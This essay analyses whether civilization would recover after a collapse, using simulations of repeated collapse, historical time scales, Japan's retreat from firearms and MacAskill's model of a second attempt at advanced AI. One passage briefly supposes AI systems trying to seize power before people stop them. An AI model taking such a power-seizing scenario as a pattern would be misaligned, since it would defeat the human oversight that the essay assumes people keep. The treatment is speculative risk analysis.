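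A commenter on Rodriguez's draft thought that low fertility would soon correct itself, because people from large families would make up a growing share of the population. Geruso and Spears reply that this works only if such families stay large and their children also have many children, and that in practice the effect has been small. They cite simulations in which a very fertile minority took about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. That is too slow to prevent a decline over the next few centuries, but short compared with most of Rodriguez's recovery times. If a society can survive that long, low fertility seems more likely to delay its recovery than to prevent it permanently.

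### Other published probabilities

MacAskill puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at "well over 95%", even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million. The philosopher Toby Ord lists unrecoverable collapse as a type of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), but thinks survivors would probably rebuild. He argues that isolated peoples have founded civilizations at least seven times, and that survivors would have crops, scrap metal and abandoned mines to start from. The seven cases are good evidence that people would build cities and invent writing again, but much weaker evidence that they would industrialize again, because industry began only once.

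Others are less confident. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, a forum post, puts the probability of economic and technological recovery above 50% but does not treat it as guaranteed. The commenter who calculated the value of unmined coal assumed a 95% chance, but only of regaining industry.

The optimistic estimates are not independent. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's draft, MacAskill advised her on the wider project, and Ord helped produce the extinction rates she used. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

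MacAskill's figure also has to include the risk that the survivors die out soon after the catastrophe, which the draft leaves aside. In a companion post, Rodriguez judges that extinction within about a generation becomes more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 separate groups, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a ruined climate could affect them all at once. The risk of early extinction should still not lower the overall estimate much if millions of people survive.

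A permanent obstacle could lower it a great deal. The formula *H* / (*H* + *T*) assumes that industry will return if people survive long enough. If there is a chance *z* that something rules it out for good, the chance of recovery becomes

(1 − *z*) × *H* / (*H* + *T*)

With *T* at 3,700 years and *H* at 870,000, the second part is 99.6%, so almost all the remaining doubt is about *z*. Better estimates of the waiting time would hardly change the answer. Someone who gave Brown a 10% chance of being right about fuel and ore could not put the probability of recovery above 90%, however quickly they expected recovery to happen if he was wrong.

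## Two estimates from historical data and simulation

Rodriguez used a single observation, the time between early farming and the British industrial revolution, to estimate how long industry would take to develop. In *How long until recovery after collapse* (2024), Florian Jehn instead added up how long past societies spent in each stage of development. Jehn estimates that people reduced to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500) to reach the level of today's richest countries.

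| Stage | Time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | About 2,000 years | Radiocarbon records of past populations; archaeology of the Near East |
| Early farming to a state like medieval England | About 2,500 years | A databank of historical societies |
| Pre-industrial state to modern economy | About 500 years | The share of workers in farming since 1300 |

Only the last 500 years would apply after a fall to pre-industrial farming. No real society has gone through the whole sequence at these speeds. Jehn combined typical times for each stage from different places and assumed good conditions throughout, including a warm and stable climate.

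### From hunting to farming

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates to track population in 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. If archaeologists have dated many remains from a century, more people were probably alive then. The researchers fitted a growth curve to each region's record and counted 154 downturns, periods when the record fell clearly below the curve.

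Jehn uses the length of a downturn as a rough guide to how long people take to adopt a way of life that supports a larger population. Jehn reports that most downturns lasted 100 to 500 years and the longest 2,000. In the original data, however, half lasted less than about a century, 31% lasted 100 to 500 years and 19% lasted longer. The 2,000-year figure probably refers to a Near Eastern downturn that took 2,070 years just to reach its lowest point, so the whole episode was longer.

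The end of a downturn was not usually a full recovery either. In 86% of cases, the record was still below its starting level when it climbed back into the range that the growth curve allowed. For these cases, Riris and colleagues' measure of recovery is

2(*b* − *x*) / ((*b* − *x*) + (*b* − *e*)) − 1

where *b* is the level before the downturn, *x* the lowest level and *e* the level at the end. Full recovery scores 1 and no recovery scores 0. The median score for all the downturns was 0.64, which corresponds to regaining about 78% of the loss.

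A bigger problem is that these figures track population, so they don't show when anyone took up farming. Hunter-gatherers who lost half their number in a drought and regained it a century later would still be hunter-gatherers. Jehn cites better evidence from a 2011 review by Zeder, which found that farming in the Near East took around 2,000 years to develop from early attempts into an established way of life. But that includes the time it took to domesticate crops, which survivors with viable crop seed could mostly skip.

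Riris and colleagues' main finding was that populations with frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better afterwards. Jehn suggests that modern civilization, which has had little practice, might therefore recover more slowly. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers calculated frequency by dividing a downturn's place in its region's sequence (first, second, third and so on) by how long it lasted. Shorter downturns therefore score as more frequent, and they also have less time to deepen, so the formula may account for part of the link between frequency and smaller losses. The sample is also a poor guide to a catastrophe that kills 90% of people, because only about a third of the downturns cut activity by more than half.

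### From villages to states

In *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (2024), Wand and Hoyer looked for a typical speed at which societies become more complex. They used Seshat, a databank with century-by-century records of more than 370 states and other political units in 35 areas. Its researchers score each society on nine characteristics, covering things like its size, layers of government, and use of information and money. The nine scores rise and fall together so closely that a single number captures 77% of the variation.

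Different areas developed at very different dates, so Wand and Hoyer lined them up by the century in which each one first crossed a threshold between low and high complexity. They then fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them:

complexity = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(−*c*(*t* − *d*)))

Here *t* is time, *b* is the low level where the curve starts, *b* + *a* is the high level where it flattens out, *c* sets the steepness, and *d* is the midpoint. The researchers refitted the curve to 1,000 random resamples of the areas. On average, the climb from clearly above the low level to just short of the high one took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with start and end points closer to the two levels. A direct count in the 22 areas that completed the climb averaged 2,200 years. Nearly all the data are from before 1850, so the high level is the most complex that pre-industrial societies became.

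These 22 areas all crossed the threshold. Twelve of the 35 never did, including every area in Australia and Oceania, and Wand and Hoyer had to leave them out. They suggest that these areas might have followed the same curve with more time, since their records cover only about six centuries on average, compared with 57 for the others. That may be right, but 2,500 years is how long the climb took where it happened, and the curve does not show how likely a farming society is to make the climb at all.

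Conquerors and neighbours also brought advances to most of the successful areas. Only the middle Yellow River valley in China and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan took more than 4,000 years. States arose early in both, with no example nearby to copy. The first region to recover after a global collapse would also lack such an example, though it might have books and ruins to learn from. Allowing 4,000 years for this stage would raise Jehn's total to 6,500 years, which is still within the published range.

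No set of institutions lasted through the whole climb in any area. The average unbroken run was about 500 years, and the longest were about 1,700. This counts against Rodriguez's largest multiplier, which depends on institutions and customs outlasting the collapse. A recovery that took thousands of years would probably have to continue through several changes of government, and perhaps of language and religion.

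### The missing wait for industry

Jehn found no study of the last stage and relied on an Our World in Data chart of the share of workers in farming since 1300. The share began to fall in about 1500 and fell much faster after about 1800. The stage therefore consists of roughly 300 years of slow preparation and 200 years of rapid change.

This is how long the change took once it began, excluding the wait before it. Jehn's last two stages take 3,000 years, compared with Rodriguez's 10,000 for the same transition. For most of the other 7,000 years, people somewhere were farming without getting much closer to industry. Song China, for example, did not industrialize even though it had a complex state and coal-fired furnaces.

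Jehn expects people to return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if the collapse has not ruined the environment, because societies in China, Europe and the Americas reached that level independently. Anything beyond that "seems quite uncertain", and Jehn does not claim that the last stage would happen again. Industry began only once, historians still disagree about why it began in Britain, and the next society would have less coal within easy reach. Jehn also has doubts about the first stage, because modern humans existed for about 200,000 years and took up farming only near the end of that period. The 5,000-year estimate therefore applies to societies that do recover, and it should be longer if they have to wait between stages.

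### A simulation of repeated collapse

Jehn and Rodriguez each consider one collapse and one recovery, but a rebuilt society could collapse again. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) allows for this in a simulation covering 1,000 years, run to estimate how much of the time a civilization would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect.

Their ten scenarios come from Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, who wrote them partly with a language model and do not claim that any is more likely than another. In one, called "Restoration", people lose advanced technology in a catastrophic collapse and rebuild with simple, locally made tools. Blanco and colleagues turned each scenario into seven numbers and ran it 200 times, varying most of the numbers slightly. The rules are the same in every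 scenario:

1. While the society is active, its technology *T* rises by a fixed amount each year and its resources *R* fall by a fixed amount.
2. It collapses when *R* reaches zero. Disasters can also cause a collapse, with a fixed chance each year.
3. At a collapse, *T* drops to a fixed fraction of its level and *R* drops to zero.
4. After a set number of dormant years, *R* returns to a fixed fraction of the original stock and the society becomes active again.

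Restoration is simple enough to work out by hand. Technology starts at 1 and rises by 0.006 a year. Resources start at 400 and fall by 1.5 a year, so they last 267 years, by which time technology has reached 2.6. The collapse leaves 30% of that, or 0.78. After 60 dormant years, a fifth of the original resources return. These 80 units last 53 years, during which technology rises by 0.32 to a second peak of only 1.1.

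| Collapse | Year | Technology just before | Technology just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 267 | 2.60 | 0.78 |
| Second | 380 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Third | 493 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 607 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Fifth | 720 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Sixth | 833 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Seventh | 947 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

This table is calculated from the paper's baseline values and excludes random disasters, which have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year in this scenario. Without them, the society is active for about 59% of the 1,000 years. In the full simulation, Blanco and colleagues found that it was active 57% of the time, first collapsed after 223 years on average, and went through about 7.5 cycles.

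Each peak equals 0.32 plus 0.3 times the previous peak, so the peaks settle at 0.32 / 0.7, or about 0.46. The society becomes active again six times in 1,000 years but never regains its first peak. After the second collapse, it never returns to its starting level. That would be an unrecoverable collapse by the definition used here, although people survive and keep rebuilding.

The paper's main measure does not capture this decline, because Blanco and colleagues count a society as active whenever it has any resources left. The measure also misses a decline in "Ouroboros", a scenario in which a small elite takes power after an AI catastrophe. That society keeps 60% of its technology at each collapse, recovers 35% of its resources and is active 87% of the time. Blanco and colleagues write that it "cycles gracefully", but by the same hand calculation its first two peaks are 1.92 and 1.48, and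 later ones would sink towards 0.81.

### What would stop the decline

Blanco and colleagues found that staying active usually depended most on how fast a society uses its resources and what share of them returns after a collapse. In Restoration, the original stock would last the full 1,000 years if the society used 0.4 units a year instead of 1.5.

Keeping more technology through each collapse would help the society more than recovering more resources. Even if all 400 units of resources returned after every collapse, the peaks would settle at 1.6 / 0.7, or about 2.3, which is below the first peak of 2.6. If the society kept 88% of its technology at each collapse instead of 30%, the usual 80 units would be enough to bring it back to 2.6 every time.

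Blanco and colleagues left this number out of their sensitivity tests because it had a negligible effect on their results. The effect is negligible because, under their rules, technology never affects resources, and none of their measures depends on the level of technology. They recommend seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge to increase the share of resources that returns. Seeds are a resource, but knowledge seems closer to technology that survives the collapse. Saving knowledge could therefore help a society get back to advanced AI much more than the paper's results suggest.

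### How far to trust the simulation

Blanco and colleagues assumed their values for the depth of collapse, the delay and the returning resources. They write that they chose values that seemed to suit each scenario's type of government and did not base them on observation. They also say they took the growth rates from the earlier paper, but Haqq-Misra and colleagues list Restoration's growth as "stable", meaning zero. With zero growth, technology would fall by 70% at each collapse and never rise again.

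Some results follow directly from the chosen input values. Two scenarios, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", never collapse in any run because Blanco and colleagues set both their resource use and their chance of disaster to zero. "Living with the Land", in which people subsist with simple tools, is active least, at 38% of the time. It has the fastest resource use of all ten scenarios, which is odd for a way of life the paper describes as low-impact.

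The simulation's rules also guarantee recovery. Every society becomes active again after its dormant period, and none can go extinct or stay dormant for good. The simulation therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance of recovery, only to show what follows if recovery always happens on schedule.

Restoration's dormant period is also short, at 60 years. Jehn expects thousands after a fall to hunting and gathering, so the scenario fits a milder collapse better. The depth of the collapse is hard to estimate more exactly because Blanco and colleagues do not say which machines a technology level of 1 or 0.46 corresponds to. A level of 0.46 might be enough for steam engines or for computers.

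The model is probably too pessimistic about resources. In it, nothing grows back while the society is active, which is reasonable for coal but not for wood. Technology also never helps people find substitutes or reach deeper deposits, although steam pumps let British miners dig deeper. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that new technology can open up new resources and suggest adding this to later versions. If better technology extended the supply, a society that grew fast enough could break out of the cycle before the stock ran out.

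### When each collapse leaves less

In another respect, the simulation is too optimistic. Restoration recovers the same 80 units after every collapse, but a real industrial society would burn more of the easily reached coal and wash more phosphorus into the sea. If the first survivors burned Wyoming's remaining coal and then collapsed, their successors would have to rely more on wood, wind and water.

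Other models of repeated collapse either keep each civilization's chance of success the same or include this decline by lowering the chance after every collapse. Suppose the first rebuilt civilization has a 50% chance of reaching advanced AI before it collapses again. If every later one also has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one of the first ten succeeds is 99.9%. If the chance instead halves after each collapse, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on, the chance that any of them ever succeeds is only about 71%, however many there are. The first three attempts account for 67 of those 71 percentage points. Repeated collapse can therefore permanently prevent advanced AI even if every individual obstacle can be overcome.

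A related approach is to assume that scarcer resources slow each recovery down. If the first recovery takes *T* years on average and each later one takes *f* times as long as the one before, recovery number *k* takes *T* × *f*^(*k* − 1) years. For people who have got that far, Rodriguez's formula then gives the chance that it comes before extinction:

*H* / (*H* + *T* × *f*^(*k* − 1))

The table uses 3,700 years for *T*, the top of Rodriguez's main range, and 870,000 years for *H*, the average time until extinction.

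| Slowdown after each collapse (*f*) | First recovery | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 times | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 4 times | 99.6% | 98% | 94% | 48% |
| 16 times | 99.6% | 94% | 48% | 0.4% |

Nobody seems to have measured *f*, and it would differ between resources. It should be higher for coal, which people can use only once, than for copper, which they can recycle. Forests and soil can recover between civilizations, so the next society might have more wood after a long gap than after a short one. A society that ran mainly on rivers, charcoal and scrap would leave more for its successors than one that ran on coal.

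The size of *f* affects what is worth doing now. If it is close to 1, people will have many chances, and it makes sense to focus on speeding up each recovery. If it is 4 or more, they may have only a few good chances, and leaving easily mined coal and phosphate in the ground could matter more than saving a few centuries. In either case, the first recovery is the least affected, because the shortages get worse only if people repeatedly rebuild industry and lose it.

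## Japan and firearms: could a rebuilt society refuse advanced AI?

Most estimates of recovery assume that people who can rebuild industry will want to, but survivors might not, especially if they blamed technology for the collapse. The best-known example of a country giving up a powerful technology is Japan, which had some of the largest gun-armed forces in the world in the 1590s and then let its gunmaking decline for two centuries. Japan had not collapsed and was a farming society throughout, so its experience is most relevant to survivors who live by pre-industrial farming.

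### Perrin's account

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made Japan's retreat from firearms famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). The historian Watt outlines the story in a review, *A Giant Step Back* (1979). Portuguese sailors brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and a nobleman bought both. By 1575 one army could field 10,000 gunners, and about 20 years later the force that invaded Korea had 40,000. Then the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603 to 1868, took control of gunmaking and allowed very little of it. Perrin thought this happened mainly because the samurai, the warrior class, hated a weapon that let a quickly trained peasant kill a master swordsman.

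An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists other reasons Perrin gave. The Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade, and many Japanese despised the Western mixture of guns, Christianity and commerce. Perrin hoped Japan's example would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. Kirkus Reviews called Japan's move away from guns history's one successful case of turning back the clock.

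The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, describes how the controls worked. In 1607 the shogunate told gunsmiths to move to one town, Nagahama, and to get approval for every order. It approved almost none except its own, and paid the smiths even when they made nothing. By 1673 its orders alternated between 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next, later falling to 35 and 250. At the later rate, the smiths would have needed about 70 years to equip the 10,000 gunners of 1575.

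### What historians corrected

Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from local gun counts. Perrin dated the abandonment to the years after 1637, but villagers in the main districts of Kumamoto, in the south, had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the local samurai had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops.

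The "sword hunt" of 1588, which ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, was mainly about who could carry swords in public. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the American occupation after 1945, when police and soldiers searched homes. By the end of March 1946 they had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords. Thousands of guns in villages are a serious problem for the claim that Japan gave guns up, although the Nippon Foundation essay complains that specialists dismissed Perrin over a few minor errors.

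Part of Perrin's account still holds. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) finds that gun production and military technology did decline, although manufacture continued and the shoguns kept their arsenals full. Guns also became ceremonial. In the 1820s, a Dutch trader watched the governor of Nagasaki set out on a hunt with many matchlocks, their fuses burning. Japan had stopped improving its guns and was still using matchlocks more than a century after European armies had replaced them with flintlocks.

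Historians disagree about why guns lost their importance in Japan. According to lupusyonderboy, Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman think it was because the wars ended, while Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately shut the industry down. Neither explanation fits the dates well. Gunsmiths at Sakai, near Osaka, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s, when the controls were decades old and the country had been at peace for a generation. Output there fell sharply only towards 1700. Some lords also still wanted guns. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a page from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and set up a hidden works that ran until the nineteenth century.

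### Why it worked, and why it ended

The shogunate was better at controlling how people used guns than at getting rid of them. In 1610 it banned villagers from using weapons in disputes over land or water, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. Lords and villagers also informally agreed not to shoot at each other, so protesters fired guns only as signals. Villages registered their guns and decided who could have one. Enomoto describes a man who lost the use of his gun because his neighbours thought he was selfish.

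These controls depended on a government strong enough to punish lords and villages, a long peace in which few people needed guns for protection, and almost no contact with foreign rivals. This isolation ended in 1853, when an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Some lords had seen the danger coming, and Saga's furnace was already casting cannon. The shogunate had restrained the lords for two centuries, but it was now nearly bankrupt and had to urge them to make their own guns. Watt doubted that a closed, feudal country at peace could prove that technology is controllable, and the policy's end supports him.

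A world government would have one advantage over the shogunate, because it would face no foreign fleets. But the self-interest that led the shogunate to restrict guns could lead a future government to build AI. Guns threatened the samurai because they made peasants dangerous. Advanced AI would most benefit the owners of the chip plants, who would probably be the rulers or their allies, and it could replace soldiers and officials who might disobey.

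### Rodriguez's case against lasting refusal

Rodriguez thinks an aversion to technology would slow recovery by a tenth at most, which would add about 400 years to a wait of 3,700. For refusal to stop progress permanently, she argues, it would have to meet three conditions:

- Every group of survivors would have to refuse, because a single exception could start industry again.
- If some groups did not agree, others would have to force them. Doing that across the whole world takes advanced weapons and surveillance, which a society without technology would not have.
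- The refusal would have to last until humanity died out.

She could not think of a technology that every country had banned and that had no working substitute. Twenty-six countries ban genetically modified foods, but others do not. A United Nations convention bans lasers that blind people permanently, so weapons makers developed lasers that blind them temporarily. Survivors who gave up fossil fuels could still industrialize with charcoal and water power.

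Rodriguez also mentions the political scientist James C. Scott's argument that most people in early farming civilizations had worse lives and died younger than before. If Scott is right, hunter-gatherers had good reasons to refuse farming. It spread anyway, probably in large part because farmers could feed more people on the same land and outnumbered their neighbours.

The first condition gets much harder to meet as the number of independent societies grows. Suppose each has a 1% chance per century of abandoning its refusal. A single society has a 90% chance of still refusing after 1,000 years, but ten societies have only a 37% chance of all still refusing. Over 10,000 years, the figures are 37% and about 1 in 23,000.

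Rodriguez says she may have underestimated norms against technology. Her argument is also mostly about technology in general, and a society could refuse advanced AI without refusing tractors or antibiotics.

### Advanced AI as a narrower target

Advanced AI is easier to single out because, with today's methods, it needs large, conspicuous chip plants and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could find these without any AI of their own, which greatly weakens Rodriguez's second condition. A government trying to suppress all machinery would have to rely on messengers on horseback, but one that banned only advanced AI would have radio, aircraft and cameras by the time anyone could make advanced chips.

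But finding a plant is easier than closing it. Making material for nuclear weapons also takes large plants, and international inspectors have looked for them since the late 1950s. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006, because no other country was willing to go to war to prevent it.

The amount of hardware a ban must control may also shrink. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year until 2029, about 120 Nvidia A100 processors could train a 2026-level model in a year, drawing about 50 kilowatts. A small water turbine could supply that, and the machines would fit in a barn. A government would then have to either restrict algorithm research and access to old papers as well, or keep everyone's chips primitive. But people would want better chips for medicine, communications and games, and a chip designed for games can also train AI. As with lasers, a permitted product would do much of what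 the banned one did.

Refusing only advanced AI does not help the refusal last. A society with every other modern technology might be only a few years from building it, so one reckless government could end centuries of restraint. Japan was in a similar position with guns. Thousands of old matchlocks were still in storehouses after the shogunate fell, and the new government fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebel samurai. A society that had also given up electricity would need much longer to reverse its decision, giving its neighbours more time to notice.

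### What survivors would remember

If the collapse only damaged industry, nearly everyone would remember it while they rebuilt. After a fall to pre-industrial farming, the people who first made advanced chips again might live centuries after the last eyewitness and would depend on books to learn about it. After a fall to hunting and gathering, the gap could be 5,000 years or more, about as long as writing has existed, and the rebuilders might know of the catastrophe only through legends and archaeology.

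MacAskill doubts that the memory of a catastrophe makes later generations more careful. He does not think the 1918 influenza pandemic left the world better prepared for Covid-19, let alone that the sixth-century plague of Justinian did. A reader replied that the response to Covid-19 was probably better than it would have been without earlier pandemics, and pointed to how quickly scientists developed vaccines.

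Both may be right, because the most useful experience was recent. Vaccine designers drew on research into SARS and MERS, two related diseases that had appeared since 2002. Taiwan and South Korea, which had suffered outbreaks of these diseases, were among the quickest to react in 2020, with laws and officials already in place. This is good evidence that people stay cautious for a decade or two after a catastrophe, but little evidence of how cautious they would be a century later, when the officials have died and nobody has tested the plans.

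A specific written warning can last longer. After a tsunami in 1933, villagers at Aneyoshi in northern Japan put up a stone with a warning not to build below it. Their descendants obeyed, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped just short of the houses. People in other towns built on low ground despite their old tsunami stones. A warning against AI would be harder to follow than one about where to build, because its writers would have to explain to people who had never seen such machines which ones were dangerous.

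Later societies would also learn about AI by studying our ruins. Another reader told MacAskill that people would work hard to recover knowledge of the lost civilization, partly because anyone who learned which inventions had paid off could get rich. If that civilization had built something like advanced AI, they would probably find out early. Investors would learn that AI was possible from the same records that contained warnings about it, and the reader thought they might start work on it sooner than we did.

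The lesson survivors drew about AI would depend partly on what caused the collapse. After a war or pandemic that had nothing to do with AI, they would have no particular reason to refuse it. If they had already lived with advanced AI, they might miss it, as post-Roman Britons might have missed tiled roofs, and want it back to cure diseases or run farms. If their civilization had collapsed before anyone built it, they would have little to remember about it, good or bad.

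A collapse caused by AI would give every group of survivors the same reason not to rebuild it, which would help meet Rodriguez's first condition. But they might not agree that AI was the cause. In one of MacAskill's scenarios, AI systems try to seize power and people stop them, but the fighting sets off nuclear strikes or wrecks the power grid. Many survivors would remember a nuclear war or a winter without electricity, and might blame a foreign government. If other AI systems had helped defeat the attempt, some people would conclude that they needed better AI for protection. Aversion to AI would probably be strongest and most widely shared after a disaster that AI had obviously caused, with no human enemy to blame.

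### Who would do the rebuilding

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, wrote in a comment on A Happier World's YouTube video about collapse that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, though nobody can rule it out. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate afterwards, because they could be much worse than today's. MacAskill expects a rebuilt world to be less democratic, since the present one is unusually democratic by historical standards, but he does not think the case for this is very strong.

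The economist Robin Hanson argues that, even without a catastrophe, low fertility will shrink mainstream society and slow its innovation, and that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will gradually replace it. The Amish of North America have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today, doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would match the world's present population in a little under 300 years. No group has kept up such growth for so long on that scale, and the Amish would run short of farmland well before then.

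A collapse might help the Amish, who already farm with horses and know how to live without the electricity grid. But it would also take away the hospitals, factory-made steel and police they rely on, and most of them would refuse to fight anyone who tried to take their food.

Each Amish congregation decides which technologies to allow, mainly by asking whether they would weaken the community. Many permit solar panels, diesel engines or tools that run on compressed air. A ban on advanced AI would need this kind of selective refusal. But congregations often disagree and sometimes split over their rules, so in a world of Amish descendants, thousands of congregations would decide separately about computers. Perhaps one in ten or more Amish children also leave, and in a population of billions, those who left could found an industrial country.

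The philosopher Karim Jebari asked in a 2019 talk how similar a recovered civilization would be to one that had never collapsed. Industry first arose only in Britain, although China and Bengal seemed to have most of what it needed, and Jebari took this as a sign that industrialization was partly luck. If he is right, survivors might rebuild a rich and stable farming civilization that never gets close enough to AI to decide whether to build it. But a single origin is weak evidence of luck, because British methods spread so fast that other regions had little time to industrialize independently.

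In a written discussion of the talk, one commenter expected technology to return in much the same order, since later inventions depend on earlier ones. They thought politics might converge too, because centuries of argument have produced no clear improvement on markets and some form of democracy. Another participant was much less sure about politics. The first commenter also saw an advantage for dictators, because markets are good at discovering what is worth making, but survivors would already know that, and a central planner can be good at pursuing a known goal. Japan's government-funded translations in the nineteenth century and China's current effort to copy chipmaking machines fit this idea. A society that rebuilt by copying might therefore reach advanced AI with a more centralized government than the countries that first developed it.

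### Permanent refusal, delay and different institutions

A refusal prevents advanced AI only if it outlasts humanity. If refusals last *L* years on average and *H* is again the average time until extinction, the same reasoning as for recovery times gives the chance that humanity ends first:

*L* / (*L* + *H*)

| Average length of refusal | *H* = 870,000 | *H* = 87,000 | *H* = 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
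| 250 years | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 2,500 years | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| 25,000 years | 3% | 22% | 64% |
| 250,000 years | 22% | 74% | 95% |

The shogunate's controls lasted about 250 years. A refusal a hundred times as durable would still probably end before humanity did, unless the natural risk of extinction is near the top of the published range. The formula may underestimate how long old customs last, since customs can become harder to break with age. But no government or written law has lasted close to 25,000 years, and the longest unbroken runs of institutions in Wand and Hoyer's data were about 1,700 years. A permanent refusal would most plausibly come from the very stable world order that Bostrom described, but Rodriguez suspects that only advanced technology could maintain such an order.

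A long but temporary refusal is much more likely than a permanent one. A 250-year refusal would change a forecast for 2150 or 2400 but hardly affect the chance that anyone ever built advanced AI. Delays could also add up if a new movement against AI arose after each bad experience with it.

People might also build advanced AI under different institutions, which is closer to what Japan did with guns. A government could license a few chip plants, as the shogunate licensed gunsmiths, and keep a register of large computers and the people allowed to use them. It would have to watch for hidden plants like the gun works at Sendai. This would need far less agreement than a complete ban, since people could still have the medicines and machines that AI helped to design. It would also give control of advanced AI to whoever ran the licensing office, so the answer to Belfield's question would matter even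 more.

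## MacAskill's model of a second attempt at advanced AI

A rebuilt society that developed advanced AI would face whatever dangers came with it, even if an earlier civilization had built it safely before collapsing. MacAskill works out how much risk this second attempt adds in *Rerunning the Time of Perils* (December 2025), a draft he posted online for comment. The "time of perils" is the astronomer Carl Sagan's name for the period in which people can destroy their civilization but have not yet made it safe.

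Much of the danger from advanced AI concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people want. MacAskill imagines that people solve this problem, even for AI far more capable than themselves, and that civilization collapses anyway. The cause could be an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or a long decline in which low fertility and a ban on AI leave too few people to keep industry going.

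### The extra risk from a setback

Let *p* be the risk of an existential catastrophe during the first attempt. If people survive that attempt, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, there is a chance *q* of a catastrophic setback, meaning one that returns technology to the level of at least 100 years earlier. The survivors' descendants then recover and try again, with a risk of *p*₂. The total risk is

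*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*₂

MacAskill calls the second term Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing a boulder uphill. He sets *p* to Ord's estimate of existential risk from all causes over the next century, which is 1 in 6, or about 17%. If *q* is 10% and the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the extra risk is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total to 18.4%.

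The effect on the risk from a particular danger can be much larger. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that sets civilization back after advanced AI, and that the second attempt at advanced AI carries a 10% existential risk. The possibility of such a setback then adds about 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, five times the direct risk.

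The formula leaves out the possibility that civilization never recovers. Including it would raise the extra risk in the first example from 1.4 points to 1.8 if the chance of recovery were 95%, which is lower than MacAskill's estimate.

Civilization could also collapse more than once. Let *E* be the risk of ever suffering an existential catastrophe, starting from a fresh attempt. Either the catastrophe happens in this attempt, or people survive, suffer a setback and face *E* all over again:

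*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *E*

Solving for *E* gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The average number of attempts is 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*). With *p* at 17%, the results are:

| Chance of a setback after each success (*q*) | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with repeated setbacks | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 24% | 29% | 1.7 |
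| 90% | 30% | 67% | 4.0 |

Repeated setbacks hardly matter unless they are likely. In the top row, lowering *p* by one percentage point reduces the eventual risk about six times as much as lowering *q* by one point, because *p* applies to every attempt. Under MacAskill's model, preventing setbacks is therefore more valuable than it would otherwise seem, but not a higher priority than making the first attempt safer, unless lowering *q* by a point is much easier than lowering *p* by a point.

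Commenters questioned both the value of *q* and its definition. One thought 10% was too high, because AI systems and robots do not catch diseases or need farms, and a few surviving machines could hold expert knowledge of nearly every field. That is a good reason to expect fewer setbacks from pandemics, but a nuclear war could also destroy the machines. MacAskill also doubts that AI would quickly make the world safe, since several rival powers might control it. Other commenters thought the 100-year threshold was wrong. A ten-year setback would force a second attempt if it destroyed every aligned system, while a 100-year setback would not if some of them kept running.

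### If the collapse comes before advanced AI

When civilization collapses before anyone has built advanced AI, the survivors' descendants face its dangers for the first time, only later. Let *c* be the chance of such a collapse and *R* the chance of recovering as far as advanced AI. The collapse changes the total risk from AI by

*c* × (*R* × *p*₂ − *p*)

If recovery is certain and *p*₂ equals *p*, the change is zero, because the collapse only postpones the danger. With *c* and *p* both at 10%, *p*₂ at 20% and *R* at 95%, the risk rises by 0.9 percentage points. With the same numbers, a collapse after advanced AI would add 1.7 points, because humanity would face the risk twice. In either case, there is also about half a point of risk that the collapse is permanent.

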